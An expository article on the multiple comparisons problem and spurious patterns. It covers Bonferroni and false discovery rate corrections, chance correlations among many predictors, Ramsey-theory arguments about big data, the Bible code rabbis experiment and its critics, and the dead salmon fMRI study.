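# Spurious patterns: why a wide enough search finds structure in almost any data

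## How a search produces patterns that mean nothing

A spurious pattern appears in the data at hand but reflects chance or the search itself, so it does not recur in new data or has no bearing on how the system works. Such patterns turn up wherever people or programs go through many candidates and keep the best one. Geneticists, brain scientists, particle physicists, investors, machine-learning researchers and readers of sacred texts have encountered them. Statisticians mostly call this the multiple comparisons problem. The more tests an analyst runs, the higher the chance that at least one gives a false positive.

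The size of the search space matters most. This space includes every pattern the search could have reported, even those nobody wrote down. A match that would be astonishing if someone had named it beforehand can be almost certain once a search has had a million chances to find something like it. The arithmetic is simple, but the chances are hard to count because many of them leave no record.

### The basic tools

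To call a pattern surprising, an analyst needs some idea of what the data would look like without it. The analyst therefore runs the same analysis on a null model, a stand-in for the data or system that lacks the structure in question, and compares the results. If the analyst suspects that a coin is biased, the null model is a fair coin.

The p-value is the probability, if the null model is true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten flips, the p-value under the null model of a fair coin is about 0.02, because 22 of the 1,024 possible sequences are at least that lopsided in either direction. The null model often has no formula, but a permutation test can build the model from the data. To test whether a drug lowered blood pressure, researchers can shuffle the labels "drug" and "placebo" among the patients ten thousand times and count how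 many shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the real one. Shuffling keeps every measurement and breaks only the link between measurement and treatment.

A false positive is a test result that indicates an effect where there is none, such as a finding that a fair coin is biased. Analysts choose in advance the rate of false positives they will accept when the null model is true. This rate is written α and is usually 0.05.

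Overfitting means fitting the accidents of a sample so closely that the fit fails on new data. A curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through ten points and miss the eleventh badly. The capacity of a class of models is how many different data sets it can fit, and this governs how far overfitting can go. The standard protection is held-out data, which the analyst keeps out of the search and uses only to check the result. For example, a trader might choose a rule using prices up to 2020, then test it once on later prices.

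### Twenty tests at five per cent

Suppose an analyst runs m tests on data with nothing in them, each with a false positive rate of α. A single test comes out negative, as it should, with probability 1 − α. If the tests are independent these probabilities multiply, so all m come out negative with probability (1 − α)^m. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

1 − (1 − α)^m.

In 20 independent tests at the 0.05 level, with no real effects in the data, the chance of no false positives is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one is about 64%. For 100 tests, it is above 99%. Twenty tests produce one false positive on average (20 × 0.05), so a table of 20 results with one marked significant is what we would expect from noise alone.

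Real tests often share data, and then the probabilities no longer multiply. By the union bound, which doesn't require independence, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, because the sum counts every overlap more than once. For m tests, each run at level α, the chance of a false positive is therefore at most mα. The Bonferroni correction keeps the overall chance at or below α by running each test at α/m. To keep it at or below 5% with twenty tests, each test is run at 0.0025. The overall chance is then 4.9% if the tests are independent and at most 5% if they aren't.

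This protection makes weak real effects harder to detect. For a normally distributed measurement, the threshold rises from 1.96 standard errors to 3.02 with 20 tests, and to about 5.45 with a million. The correction is also stricter than necessary when the tests overlap heavily. Twenty copies of the same test carry a 5% risk of a false positive, compared with 64% for twenty independent tests, yet Bonferroni still cuts that 5% to 0.25%. Some procedures instead limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. Under either approach, m has to include every test that anyone ran, even those left out of the paper.

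### The best of many useless predictors

Many searches don't count passes and failures at all. They rank the candidates and keep the winner. Take a target with n observations and m candidate predictors, every one of them noise. The correlation of one such predictor with the target scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. Measured in those units, the chance of a value beyond t falls off roughly as e^(−t²/2), so among m predictors about m·e^(−t²/2) should lie beyond t. The largest sits near the point where that count drops to one. Solving for t gives √(2 ln m), and hence a best correlation of roughly

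√(2 ln m / n).

In *Variance Estimation Using Refitted Cross-validation in Ultrahigh Dimensional Regression*, Fan, Guo and Hao (2010) prove this as a limit for independent, normally distributed data and simulate it with 50 observations and between 10 and 5,000 predictors. The numbers for their four settings are as follows.

| Noise predictors | √(2 ln m / n), n = 50 | Median best correlation | p-value of that winner, taken alone |
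|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.0007 |
| 5,000 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.0001 |

A search through 1,000 columns of random numbers typically finds one that correlates at 0.46 with the target. Someone who reported only that column would give a p-value of 0.0007, which would be correct if they had chosen the column in advance.

The simple formula gives somewhat higher values than the medians in the table, partly because it drops the ln ln m term. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) shows that n times the squared best correlation centres near 2 ln m − ln ln m. The medians are based on the exact distribution of a single chance correlation, which is given in *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017). That paper also warns that, for a fixed n, the best correlation can get close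 to 1 as the number of predictors grows.

Their paper also analyzes real genetic data from 90 people, with 47,292 probes that each measure the activity of a gene. The task was to predict the activity of another gene, CHRNA6, which has drawn interest in research on nicotine addiction. A standard selection method picked 25 probes, and a model refitted on those 25 correlated with the target at 0.92. But a correlation that high can arise by chance, because there are about 5 × 10^91 ways to choose 25 probes out of 47,292, and each choice comes with 25 adjustable weights. Fan, Shao and Zhou worked out how well the best model of a given size would fit a target unrelated to any probe. With 23 probes, the median correlation was 0.99, against 0.91 for the real fit. Only very small models fit the real target better than chance usually would. With three probes, the real fit reached 0.70, and chance alone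 reached 0.69 one time in ten.

A predictor selected because of a chance correlation also distorts whatever the analyst computes next. Fan, Guo and Hao wanted to estimate how much noise a data set contains. If a useless predictor correlates with the noise at 0.46, a fit that includes it appears to explain 0.46², or about a fifth, of the noise, so the noise estimate is about a fifth too low. They correct this with held-out data. They split the data at random into two halves, select predictors on one half and refit the model on the other, then swap the halves and average the results. A useless predictor that did well in the first half should do no better than any other useless predictor in the second, and in their simulations the large bias almost disappeared.

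### Counting the search in bits

If a search covers 2^k candidates, and each has a probability of 2^−k of matching by chance, the expected number of matches is 2^k × 2^−k = 1. For example, if 1,024 people each predict ten coin flips, on average one of them gets all ten right. That person's perfect record is not evidence of foresight, because a ten-bit search offsets its ten bits of improbability.

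A pattern counts as evidence only if it is improbable enough to outweigh the number of candidates searched. If the pattern has a chance probability of 2^−b and the search covered 2^k candidates, then by the union bound the chance of finding such a pattern somewhere is at most 2^(k−b). This is the Bonferroni correction written in logarithms. The winning column from the 1,000 above has a p-value of 0.0007, so b is about 10.5, and searching 1,000 columns makes k about 10. The bound is therefore about 0.7, which is much too high to justify publishing the result.

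The same calculation shows why held-out data are so effective. If the one person with the perfect record makes ten more flips, the candidate is already fixed, so the second search has a width of zero and all ten new bits count.

### Where to look, what to accept, what to aim at

In the examples so far, m was known. In practice, a search has at least three kinds of freedom, and analysts tend to count only one.

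The familiar kind of freedom in a search is the choice of where to look, such as which column, which region of an image, or which span of years. These choices usually leave a record, even if only in the code.

A looser definition of a match also makes chance matches more likely. The probability that two people share a birthday is 1 in 365. If birthdays within a week of each other count, the probability rises to 15 in 365, or about 1 in 24. A match is then 15 times as likely, even though the number of pairs examined hasn't changed. Allowing alternative spellings, rounding, time lags or a choice of similarity measures has the same effect, and an analyst who chooses one of these after seeing which works has in effect tried them all.

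A searcher can also choose the target after seeing the data. The Texas sharpshooter of the old joke fires at the side of a barn, then paints a bullseye around the tightest cluster of holes. None of his shots counts as a hit, because he wasn't aiming at anything. This freedom is the hardest to account for, because doing so would mean counting every bullseye he would have painted if the bullets had landed elsewhere, and no list of those exists.

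The number of chances a search has to find a match is the number of places searched, multiplied by the number of acceptable definitions of a match and the number of targets that would have seemed equally interesting. Measured in bits, the three counts add. A search over 1,000 places with 8 definitions and 16 targets has 128,000 chances, or about 17 bits. The choices usually overlap, so the effective number is smaller. A permutation test can estimate it if the analyst shuffles the target, reruns the entire search each time and records only the best result, because the real best result is then compared with other best results rather than with an average candidate. The test covers only the choices programmed into the rerun. When analysts choose the target after seeing the data, the only reliable remedy is to fix the target and then collect new data.

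### Order that no data set can avoid

Some patterns don't depend on luck. Ramsey theory studies how much disorder a system can hold before some order has to appear, as Macdonald (2026) explains in *Mathematicians are closing in on the hidden order inside chaos*. In any group of six people, for example, there are three who all know one another or three who are all strangers to one another.

The proof starts with any one guest, A. Each of the other five is either an acquaintance of A or a stranger, so at least three of them fall into the same group. Suppose A knows B, C and D. If any two of these know each other, those two and A are three mutual acquaintances. If no two of them do, B, C and D are three mutual strangers. If A is instead a stranger to three of the guests, the same reasoning works with "acquaintance" and "stranger" swapped. Five people are not enough. If they sit at a round table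 and each knows only the two neighbours, no three of them are all mutual acquaintances or all mutual strangers.

Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, used results of this kind to argue against Chris Anderson, a former editor-in-chief of *Wired*, who had written in 2008 that with enough data correlation can replace theory. They begin with van der Waerden's theorem, which guarantees that, for any k, every sufficiently long string of symbols from a finite alphabet contains the same symbol at k equally spaced positions. The string 01100110 has no three equal symbols at equal spacing, but appending a 0 makes positions 1, 5 and 9 match, and appending a 1 makes positions 3, 6 and 9 match. All 512 binary strings of length nine contain such a triple. A data miner who sees an event recur at regular intervals might take the pattern for a law.

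Calude and Longo then turn to the general form of Ramsey's theorem. It covers any rule that sorts all the pairs (or triples, or larger sets) of items in a database into a fixed number of classes. For any group size b, a large enough database contains b items whose pairs all fall into the same class. They treat the class as the result of a test for correlation. Since the theorem applies to every large enough database, including one filled by a random number generator, the correlation exists only because the database is large.

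Deciding whether a correlation is spurious ordinarily requires a theory of the subject, but Calude and Longo avoid this by defining a correlation as spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database. They call a string random if no much shorter description of it exists, and nearly all strings qualify. Zenil (2013) explains why in *Algorithmic Data Analytics, Small Data Matters and Correlation versus Causation*. There are far fewer short descriptions than long strings, so most strings cannot have one. Fewer than one string in 2^m can be shortened by more than m bits. Calude and Longo conclude from this that the overwhelming majority of correlations are spurious.

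### How far the Ramsey argument reaches

The conclusion is stronger than the theorems support, partly because the group needed to guarantee a pattern grows quickly with the size of the pattern. It takes 18 people to guarantee four mutual acquaintances or four mutual strangers. *Small Ramsey numbers in Lean* (Kejriwal, 2026) proves this and the six-person case in a form that a computer can check. *Lower bounds for Ramsey numbers* (Cremer, 2026) reports an arrangement of 344 points, found using search code written by an AI coding agent, with no eight mutually linked and no ten mutually unlinked.

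The growth follows from the union bound. If a coin flip decides whether each pair among N records is linked, a given group of k records has k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and the probability that the group is uniform, with all its pairs linked or all unlinked, is 2 × 2^(−k(k−1)/2). For N up to 2^(k/2) and k of three or more, the sum of these probabilities over every possible group of k is below one, so at least one outcome of the coin flips contains no uniform group of k. Paul Erdős published this argument in 1947. A million is a little less than 2^20, so a database of a million records need not contain a uniform group of even 40. For equally spaced matching symbols, Calude and Longo quote Timothy Gowers's upper bound on the length needed, a tower of five 2s with k + 9 at the top. The bound is very loose, since the true length for k = 3 is nine, but it is too large to guarantee such a pattern in any existing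 database.

A more serious problem is that Ramsey's theorem guarantees some regularity but doesn't specify which. Calude and Svozil (2019) acknowledge this in *Spurious, Emergent Laws in Number Worlds* with the old example of two people in Paris who must have the same number of hairs on their heads, though the proof doesn't identify them. The problem is worse for a data miner because, if the classes are "correlated" and "uncorrelated", the guaranteed group may consist of variables that are uncorrelated with one another.

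Pawliuk and Waddell (2018), in *Using Ramsey Theory to Measure Unavoidable Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, give an example from trade between 214 countries. They linked each country to its five largest import partners and its five largest export partners. In 85.0% of all triples of countries, the three pairs were alike, meaning all linked or all unlinked. A theorem of the mathematician Adolph Goodman shows that at least 24.7% of triples must be alike in any network of this size. Nearly all of the excess over that minimum comes from countries that do not trade much with each other, since 84.8% of triples had no links and 0.2% had all three.

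Goodman's minimum approaches one quarter as a network grows, which is about what fair coin flips would produce, since three flips agree with probability 2 × (1/2)³. The minimum is the wrong comparison for a sparse network. Only 1,363 of the 22,791 pairs of countries are linked, about 6%, and if those links fell at random, about 83% of triples would still be alike. Against that null model, 85% is unremarkable, but the 0.2% of triples that are fully linked is roughly ten times what chance would give. A stricter null model would also preserve each country's number of links, since a hub like China, with 162, affects many triples.

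The step from "most strings are random" to "most correlations are spurious" also has a gap. It assumes that data are drawn evenly from all possible strings, and nobody collects data that way. Calude and Longo cite a benchmark in which file compression saved 13.6% on average, and they calculate that a random string of 2,048 bits has less than one chance in 10^82 of shrinking that much. If ordinary files routinely shrink that much, they are not random strings.

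Their warning about searching without a theory still holds, but the calculation with 1,000 columns and 50 observations supports it better than Ramsey theory does. That calculation also corrects their claim that more data bring more meaningless correlations. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (Fan, Han and Liu, 2013) distinguishes large samples from large numbers of variables and attributes spurious correlation to the latter. In √(2 ln m / n), the number of variables, m, enters only through its logarithm, while the number of observations, n, is a direct divisor. With a million noise predictors, roughly 2,800 observations are enough to hold the largest chance correlation to about 0.1.

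## Names and dates in the Book of Genesis

In 1994 a statistics journal published evidence that the Hebrew text of Genesis contains the names of famous rabbis close to their dates of birth or death, although the rabbis lived many centuries after it was written. The reported p-value was about 1 in 60,000. Five years later, critics showed in the same journal how a novel could produce a similar result.

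The names and dates are equidistant letter sequences, which are words spelled by evenly spaced letters. To find one, a reader ignores spaces and punctuation, picks a starting letter and takes every d-th letter after it. A word of k letters starting at position n occupies positions n, n + d, n + 2d, ..., n + (k − 1)d. The skip, d, is negative if the word runs backwards. Some decades earlier, Rabbi Weissmandel searched by eye and found that the first T in Genesis starts a sequence with a skip of 50 that spells TORH, the Hebrew word Torah.

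### How many sequences to expect

A word of k letters at skip d stretches over (k − 1)d + 1 positions, so a text of N letters has N − (k − 1)d places where it could start. That number falls steadily from about N at the smallest skips to zero when d reaches N/(k − 1). It averages N/2, so the forward skips give about N²/(2(k − 1)) sequences. Backward skips double the total to

N²/(k − 1).

Genesis has 78,064 letters and about 1.5 billion sequences of five equally spaced letters. If the 22 Hebrew letters were equally common, one sequence in 22⁵, or 5.2 million, would spell a given five-letter word, so Genesis would contain about 300 copies of it. Words made of common letters appear much more often. In *The Torah Codes*, Bar-Hillel, Bar-Natan and McKay (1998) count 56,769 copies of TORH, against about 8,700 if all letters were equally common. They expect about three copies at any given skip.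 Weissmandel's discovery is therefore notable only because one copy starts at the first T and has 49 letters between each of its letters and the next, a number with a special meaning in Judaism. Nobody had named either feature in advance, so they have no meaningful p-value.

Pairs of related words are nearly as easy to find. Doron Witztum, who co-wrote the 1994 paper, had the idea of writing Genesis in rows of equal length. In rows of 1,000 letters, a word with a skip of 1,000 reads straight down the page, and a word with a skip of 1,001 runs diagonally. If two five-letter words occur 300 times each, they form 90,000 pairs of occurrences, and a searcher can try thousands of row lengths until some pair falls within a small window.

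The journalist Michael Drosnin filled a 1997 bestseller, *The Bible Code*, with such windows. In the best known, the name of Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli prime minister murdered in 1995, appears at a skip of almost 5,000 letters and crosses a verse of Deuteronomy that Drosnin translated as "an assassin who will assassinate". Drosnin told *Newsweek* that he would believe his critics when they found the assassination of a prime minister in *Moby Dick*. McKay soon found Rabin's there, along with those of Kennedy, Trotsky and Martin Luther King, and a "prediction" of Drosnin's own murder. Drosnin could have counted any famous death, in any wording and any window, as a match, so there is no definite number of chances to correct for. Witztum and his co-author Eliyahu Rips, a mathematician at the Hebrew University, also rejected Drosnin's book.

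### The experiment with the famous rabbis

Witztum and Rips wanted a test with a fixed target. For *Equidistant Letter Sequences in the Book of Genesis* (1994), Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg chose rabbis from an encyclopedia. Their first list had 34 men whose entries filled at least three columns and mentioned a date of birth or death. The statistician Persi Diaconis asked for a fresh sample, so they added a second list of 32 men with entries between one and a half and three columns long. The published test covers only the second list.

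Each rabbi had up to eleven names, including nicknames and acronyms. Hebrew dates are written in letters, and the authors wrote each day and month in three forms, roughly like "May 1st", "1st of May" and "on May 1st". This gave about 300 name-date pairs. Only somewhat more than half had a measurable distance, partly because long words can be missing from the text. By the formula above, the expected number of occurrences of an eight-letter word with average letters is only 0.016.

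The distance between a name and a date takes several steps to calculate:

1. For each word, take the occurrences with the smallest skips, up to a limit at which chance would supply ten.
2. Pair each occurrence of the name with each occurrence of the date, and write the text in up to twenty row lengths that suit their skips. For each row length, add three squared distances on the page: between neighbouring letters of the name, between neighbouring letters of the date, and between the two closest letters of the name and the date. A small sum means a compact arrangement, so the score is one divided by the sum.
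3. Add the scores over the row lengths. Give more weight to pairs in which both occurrences have the smallest skip for their word over a large part of the text, then add up all the pairs.
4. Repeat the calculation for 124 distorted versions of the words, in which each of the last three spacings can be up to two letters too long or too short. The distance is the fraction of all 125 versions, the true one included, that score at least as well as the true one.

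The result lies between 1/125 and 1, and a small value means the words are close. The authors combined all the distances into two statistics. One counts the distances of 0.2 or less, and the other depends on the product of all the distances. They computed each one with and without names of the plain form "Rabbi X", which gives four statistics in total.

To build a null model, the authors then ran a permutation test, shuffling the dates among the 32 rabbis 999,999 times and recalculating the four statistics each time. On the best of the four, the true pairing ranked fourth out of a million. They multiplied the resulting p-value of 0.000004 by four, the Bonferroni correction for testing four statistics, and reported 0.000016. The same lists produced no unusual results in Isaiah, in four scrambled versions of Genesis or in the first 78,064 letters of a Hebrew *War and Peace*. The journal's editor,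 Robert Kass, wrote that the referees were baffled, and he offered the paper to readers as "a challenging puzzle".

### Which names, and which spellings

McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues (1999), in *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle*, looked for the explanation in the word list. The encyclopedia determined which rabbis to include, apart from a few mistakes, but no rule determined which names to use for them. Rabbinical literature uses many names for the same man, often in several spellings, and the 1994 list contained far fewer than half of these names. Witztum and colleagues attributed the selection to S. Z. Havlin, a bibliographer at Bar-Ilan University, who had searched a database of rabbinical writings. But the list omits many names found in the database and includes some that are not in it. Havlin later explained that he had relied on scholarly judgement and might decide some cases differently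 if he repeated the work.

The dates also involved a choice, because Hebrew has at least eight regular ways to write a day and month. When McKay and colleagues tested each one alone, the three used in the 1994 paper each did very well on at least one of the two lists. None of the other five had a permutation rank (the share of shuffles that do at least as well as the true pairing) below 0.046 on either list. The 1994 paper also included an obsolete way of writing the 15th and 16th of the month that few non-scholars would recognize. Leaving it out makes the second list's result about five times weaker.

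A few such changes can greatly alter the result. Removing the four rabbis who strengthen it most weakens the significance level from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 30. One of the 102 names contributes a factor of ten by itself.

Bar-Natan and McKay tested whether the choice of names alone could produce such a result by making their own list for *War and Peace*. They kept 83 of the original names, dropped 20 and added 29, often just replacing one accepted spelling with another. They left the dates unchanged. The new list reached a significance level of one in a million in *War and Peace* and nothing of interest in Genesis. Menachem Cohen, a Bible scholar at Bar-Ilan, saw "no essential difference" in quality between the two lists, and a rabbi who examined both called them "equally appalling".

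Twenty independent yes-or-no choices about names produce about a million possible lists, enough that a one-in-a-million result could turn up by chance. Finding such a result doesn't require trying every list, because each name can be checked separately against its own rabbi's dates.

### Why shuffling the dates gives no protection

The permutation test does not guard against this, even though every shuffle uses the same names, dates and text. The selection happened before the shuffling and favoured only the true pairing.

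Suppose that each of 32 rabbis has one date and two equally acceptable spellings of his name, and that the text contains no code, so the distance between any spelling and any date is a random number between 0 and 1. If someone keeps the spelling that falls closer to each rabbi's date, the distances in the finished list average about 1/3, because that is the average of the smaller of two random numbers. Shuffling the dates pairs each spelling with a date it was not chosen to match, and the average returns to about 1/2. The mean of 32 such distances has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the average for the true pairing is more than three standard deviations below the shuffled average, and only about one shuffle in 2,000 would match it. With three spellings to choose from, the true pairing averages about 1/4, and fewer than one shuffle in a million would match it.

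The p-value in this example is valid evidence that the names lie closer to their own dates than to other people's, but they do so because of the selection. Rerunning the whole search for every shuffle would correct for this, but an expert can't repeat their judgement a million times. The control texts don't help either, since a list fitted to Genesis would be expected to fail in Isaiah.

McKay and colleagues found another fault in the test, unrelated to selection. Because some rabbis have more names and dates than others, different shuffles produce different numbers of word pairs, and the true pairing produces more word pairs than about 98% of shuffles do. They could not say how much this affected the result. Diaconis had proposed a version of the test that first reduces each combination of a rabbi and a date to a single number, and it gives results hundreds of times weaker.

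### Looking for traces of tuning

The *War and Peace* list proves that someone could have produced the 1994 result by choosing names, but not that anyone did. To look for evidence of that, McKay and colleagues listed the decisions in the original procedure that looked arbitrary and changed them one at a time. They called any process that had biased the data towards success "tuning", without saying who did it or how. If a real code were present and the decisions had been made without knowing how they would affect the result, some changes should strengthen the result and others should weaken it.

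Nearly all of the changes the critics tried weakened the result. They tested 67 alternatives to the formula for compactness, and none improved the permutation rank of either list. The limit of ten expected occurrences is especially telling, because Witztum and colleagues had said they set it only to save computing time. Changing the limit to five makes the second list's rank about 20 times worse, while limits of 20 and 50 make it 7 and 79 times worse. There were exceptions, such as using five row lengths per skip instead of ten, which would have improved the second list's rank fivefold.

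The original authors need not have tried all these formulas and kept the best. If someone picks names because they do well under one measure, some will have done well by luck, and that luck won't carry over to another measure. The measure then looks carefully chosen even if nobody considered an alternative. Bar-Hillel and colleagues point out that their *War and Peace* list would fare much the same under these checks, even though they took the procedure from the 1994 paper and adjusted only the names.

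The study of variations has limits as a test for tuning. The changes overlap, so nobody can multiply their probabilities, and McKay and colleagues give no overall p-value. A result that was extreme by luck alone would also weaken under most small changes, because of regression to the mean. McKay accepts this in *The Analysis of Variations*, his reply to Witztum's objections, and lists luck, selected data and a selected procedure as possible explanations. He also revises the critics' original account, saying that selection of names may not explain the whole pattern because the measure had changed between versions. The program that the original authors distributed doesn't reproduce the distances in their early drafts. McKay still considers the names the main cause.

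Two other checks support the same conclusion. If the limit of ten was only a way to save time, sequences slightly beyond it should carry some of the signal. McKay and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the pairs that a limit of 20 would add, and no permutation rank was below 0.34. The second check compared the two lists' scores on the product statistic, which differed by a factor of only 1.12 in the early drafts. When the critics divided the 66 rabbis at random into groups of 34 and 32, the median factor was about 700, and fewer than one division in a hundred came out as close as the original. Even a real code would not explain such close agreement, but someone who expected a replication to match the first result might stop adjusting the list once it did. The critics treat this finding with caution because they noticed the agreement only after looking at the data.

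### New lists

McKay and colleagues also commissioned Simcha Emanuel, a historian at Tel Aviv University, to compile names for the rabbis without consulting the original lists. But for a re-enactment of the second experiment, he saw the names and spelling rules of the first list and tried to follow its style. Other tests kept the original names and replaced the dates. The results in Genesis for the second list, and for 26 rabbis with shorter entries, are as follows.

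| Data | Lowest permutation rank |
|---|---|
| Names and dates of the 1994 paper | 0.0000007 |
| Emanuel's names, same 32 rabbis | 0.233 |
| Emanuel's names, 26 further rabbis | 0.404 |
| Re-enactment of the second experiment | 0.254 |
| Original names, years instead of days and months | 0.053 |
| Original names, titles of the rabbis' books | 0.228 |

The first figure is lower than the published one because the critics ran 200 million shuffles. They later pointed out that Emanuel's names in the re-enactment differed in style from the first list in two ways, and he revised them. The overall significance level was then 0.066, the closest his data came to success. Witztum argued that Emanuel's data supported the code, but McKay and Kalai reject his methods as scientifically invalid in *Replication of the famous rabbis experiment*.

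The result also depends on the choice of text. The 1994 paper used an edition that the publisher Koren printed in 1962. Handwritten copies of Genesis differ from one another by a few letters to thousands, and a single insertion or deletion destroys every sequence that spans it. When McKay and colleagues deleted ten letters at random places, the second list's result became weaker by an average factor of 4,000. A code in the original Genesis is therefore very unlikely to have survived the copying. McKay and colleagues also tried nine variants of the text, some from old manuscripts, and the Koren edition gave a stronger result than any of them on both lists.

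### The defence and the committee

Witztum has defended the experiment ever since. In *A Refutation Refuted* (Witztum, 1998), he mainly argues that Havlin's list followed rules that the *War and Peace* list broke. McKay and colleagues reply that Havlin first set out most of these rules in 1996, about ten years after the lists, and that the lists don't follow them consistently. An argument about which spellings are proper can continue indefinitely, so new data from people with no stake in the result were a better test.

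The best attempt came from a committee at the Hebrew University. The game theorist Robert Aumann chaired it, and its members included Rips for the supporters and Bar-Natan for the critics. The committee tested a claim by Harold Gans, a cryptologist who had worked for the US Defense Department. Gans had replaced the dates with the rabbis' cities of birth and death and reported a strong result. Bar-Natan (2002), in *The Gans Report*, describes the committee's two experiments. The first followed Gans's procedure closely, and the second started afresh. Outside experts supplied the place names without knowing how anyone would analyze them. Out of a million pairings, the true one ranked 578,075th in the first experiment and 463,406th in the second. McKay did the calculation, and Witztum confirmed it. Aumann and Furstenberg (2004), in *Findings of the Committee to Investigate the Gans-Inbal Results*,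 concluded that both tests had failed to confirm the code.

They were the only members to sign the report. Bar-Natan and Rips had left the committee, and Isaak Lapides refused to sign because the experts had made many mistakes. Szpiro (2006) recounts in *The Secret Life of Numbers* that the experts confused Toledo with Tudela, and Rabbi Sharabi with Rabbi Shabazi. The complaint has some force, since errors in the data could hide a real effect. But Witztum's response in *Analyses of the “Gans” Committee Report* (Aumann, Furstenberg and colleagues, 2004) repeats the original problem, because he changed the fresh list after it had failed. He added the special Hebrew names of a few communities, put "community of" in front of the place names, and applied spelling rules that the committee had adopted for the other experiment. The best permutation rank became 0.0006. Each change has a reason, as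 did each change in the *War and Peace* list.

Aumann had followed the research for nearly twenty years and had long thought the case for the code ironclad. The critics convinced him that the data could have been manipulated, but not that anyone had done so. He knew people on both sides and found deliberate manipulation hard to believe, but the code even harder. After the committee's work, he returned to his initial view that the code was improbable.

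Witztum (2020), in *סיגנל של מערכת צפני ELS*, proposes a more interesting test. The signal of a list tuned to one stretch of text should fade when the text gets longer, because nobody fitted the names to the added letters. When he doubled the length of the *War and Peace* text, the tuned list's signal fell by a factor of about 1,000. When he doubled the length of the Genesis text by adding letters from the later books of the Torah, he reports that the original list's signal grew by a factor of about 2,300. He then scrambled the words within the verses of the added half, and 48 of 50,000 scrambled versions showed growth at least as large, a p-value just under 0.001.

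That growth comes entirely from the statistic that counts small distances. The product statistic, which had ranked the true pairing fourth in a million in 1994, fell to about a fifth of its earlier strength, and Witztum's measure uses the more favourable of the two changes. His scrambled versions follow the same rule, so the p-value accounts for that choice. It doesn't account for the decisions to double the text, leave out the "Rabbi X" names and scramble words within verses, all made when the lists and the text had been available for decades. Ten independent yes-or-no decisions about the design would be enough to offset a p-value of 0.001.

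## A dead salmon in a brain scanner

Unlike the choices behind the rabbis' names, the tests in a brain scan can be counted, yet many researchers in the 2000s published results without correcting for the number of tests. In 2009 a group of psychologists demonstrated the danger by scanning a dead salmon.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity through its effect on the blood. Active tissue receives more oxygen-rich blood than it needs. Haemoglobin has different magnetic properties with and without oxygen, so the signal rises slightly a few seconds after the activity does. The scanner divides the head into small boxes called voxels and records one number for each every two or three seconds. A whole brain contains roughly 50,000 voxels if each is 3 mm on a side, according to *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*.

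To find the regions that respond to a task, the software predicts how a voxel's signal would rise and fall if it followed the task's timetable, then tests how well each voxel fits that prediction. One comparison, such as "looking at faces" against "resting", therefore takes 50,000 tests. Even at a strict threshold of p < 0.001, about 50 voxels would pass in a brain that did nothing.

### Sixteen voxels

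Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned the brain of a dead salmon for *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. The fish was 18 inches long and weighed 3.8 pounds. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what each person was feeling. Ten seconds of photographs alternated with twelve seconds of rest for five and a half minutes.

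The researchers then tested 8,064 voxels for a difference in signal between the photograph and rest periods, using a threshold of p < 0.001 and no correction for multiple comparisons. Sixteen voxels passed, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. When they applied the correction, none passed, even when they raised the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%.

Chance alone would produce about eight false positives on average (8,064 × 0.001), so the salmon had twice the expected number. If the voxels were independent, 16 or more false positives would turn up in just under 1% of scans, and they would be scattered around the fish. But neighbouring voxels are correlated, partly because of how blood flow affects the signal and partly because researchers smooth the images by replacing each voxel with a weighted average of its surroundings. Correlation doesn't change the expected number, because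 averages add up whether or not the tests are independent, but it makes false positives come in clumps, so the total varies much more from scan to scan. If they always came in clumps of eight, with one clump per scan on average, about 37% of scans would have no false positives and 26% would have at least 16.

The true average may also have been above eight. The analysis treated successive images of the same voxel as independent, but they resemble one another, and ignoring that can make individual p-values too small.

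Correlated voxels are also a reason to avoid the Bonferroni correction, which would require a p-value of about 0.000006 at each voxel and miss many real effects. Bennett and colleagues instead used Gaussian random field theory to estimate how smooth the image was and calculate how high the peaks in equally smooth noise would reach. Their second correction controlled the false discovery rate.

In a journal version of the poster, Bennett and colleagues counted how many fMRI papers from 2008 had corrected for multiple comparisons. In five journals, 347 of 490 had done so, or 71%. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers had. Many of the others relied on a p-value threshold between 0.001 and 0.005 and ignored clusters below some minimum size. They used the same cutoffs whether they searched 15,000 voxels or 45,000, so the cutoffs could not have given equal protection against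 false positives.

People often cite the salmon as proof that fMRI is unreliable. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) blame the paper's only picture of the results, which shows the red voxels before correction. The paper reports only in the text that none remained after correction. They scanned another fish while showing it a flashing checkerboard, and again the clusters disappeared after correction. The original experiment has also become a model for testing methods meant to explain neural networks, as in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025).

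### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard way to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the findings. To keep the rate at or below q, an analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one at rank k a limit of kq/m. The analyst then finds the largest p-value within its limit and reports that result and every result with a smaller p-value. Here is an example with ten tests and q = 0.05.

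| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.042 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.11 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 | 0.26 | 0.035 | No |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.040 | No |
| 9 | 0.63 | 0.045 | No |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.050 | No |

The fourth p-value is the last one within its limit, so the analyst reports the first four results, including the third, even though its p-value of 0.017 is above its limit. Five results would pass at 0.05 without any correction, and only two would pass with the Bonferroni correction, which uses a limit of 0.005 for every test.

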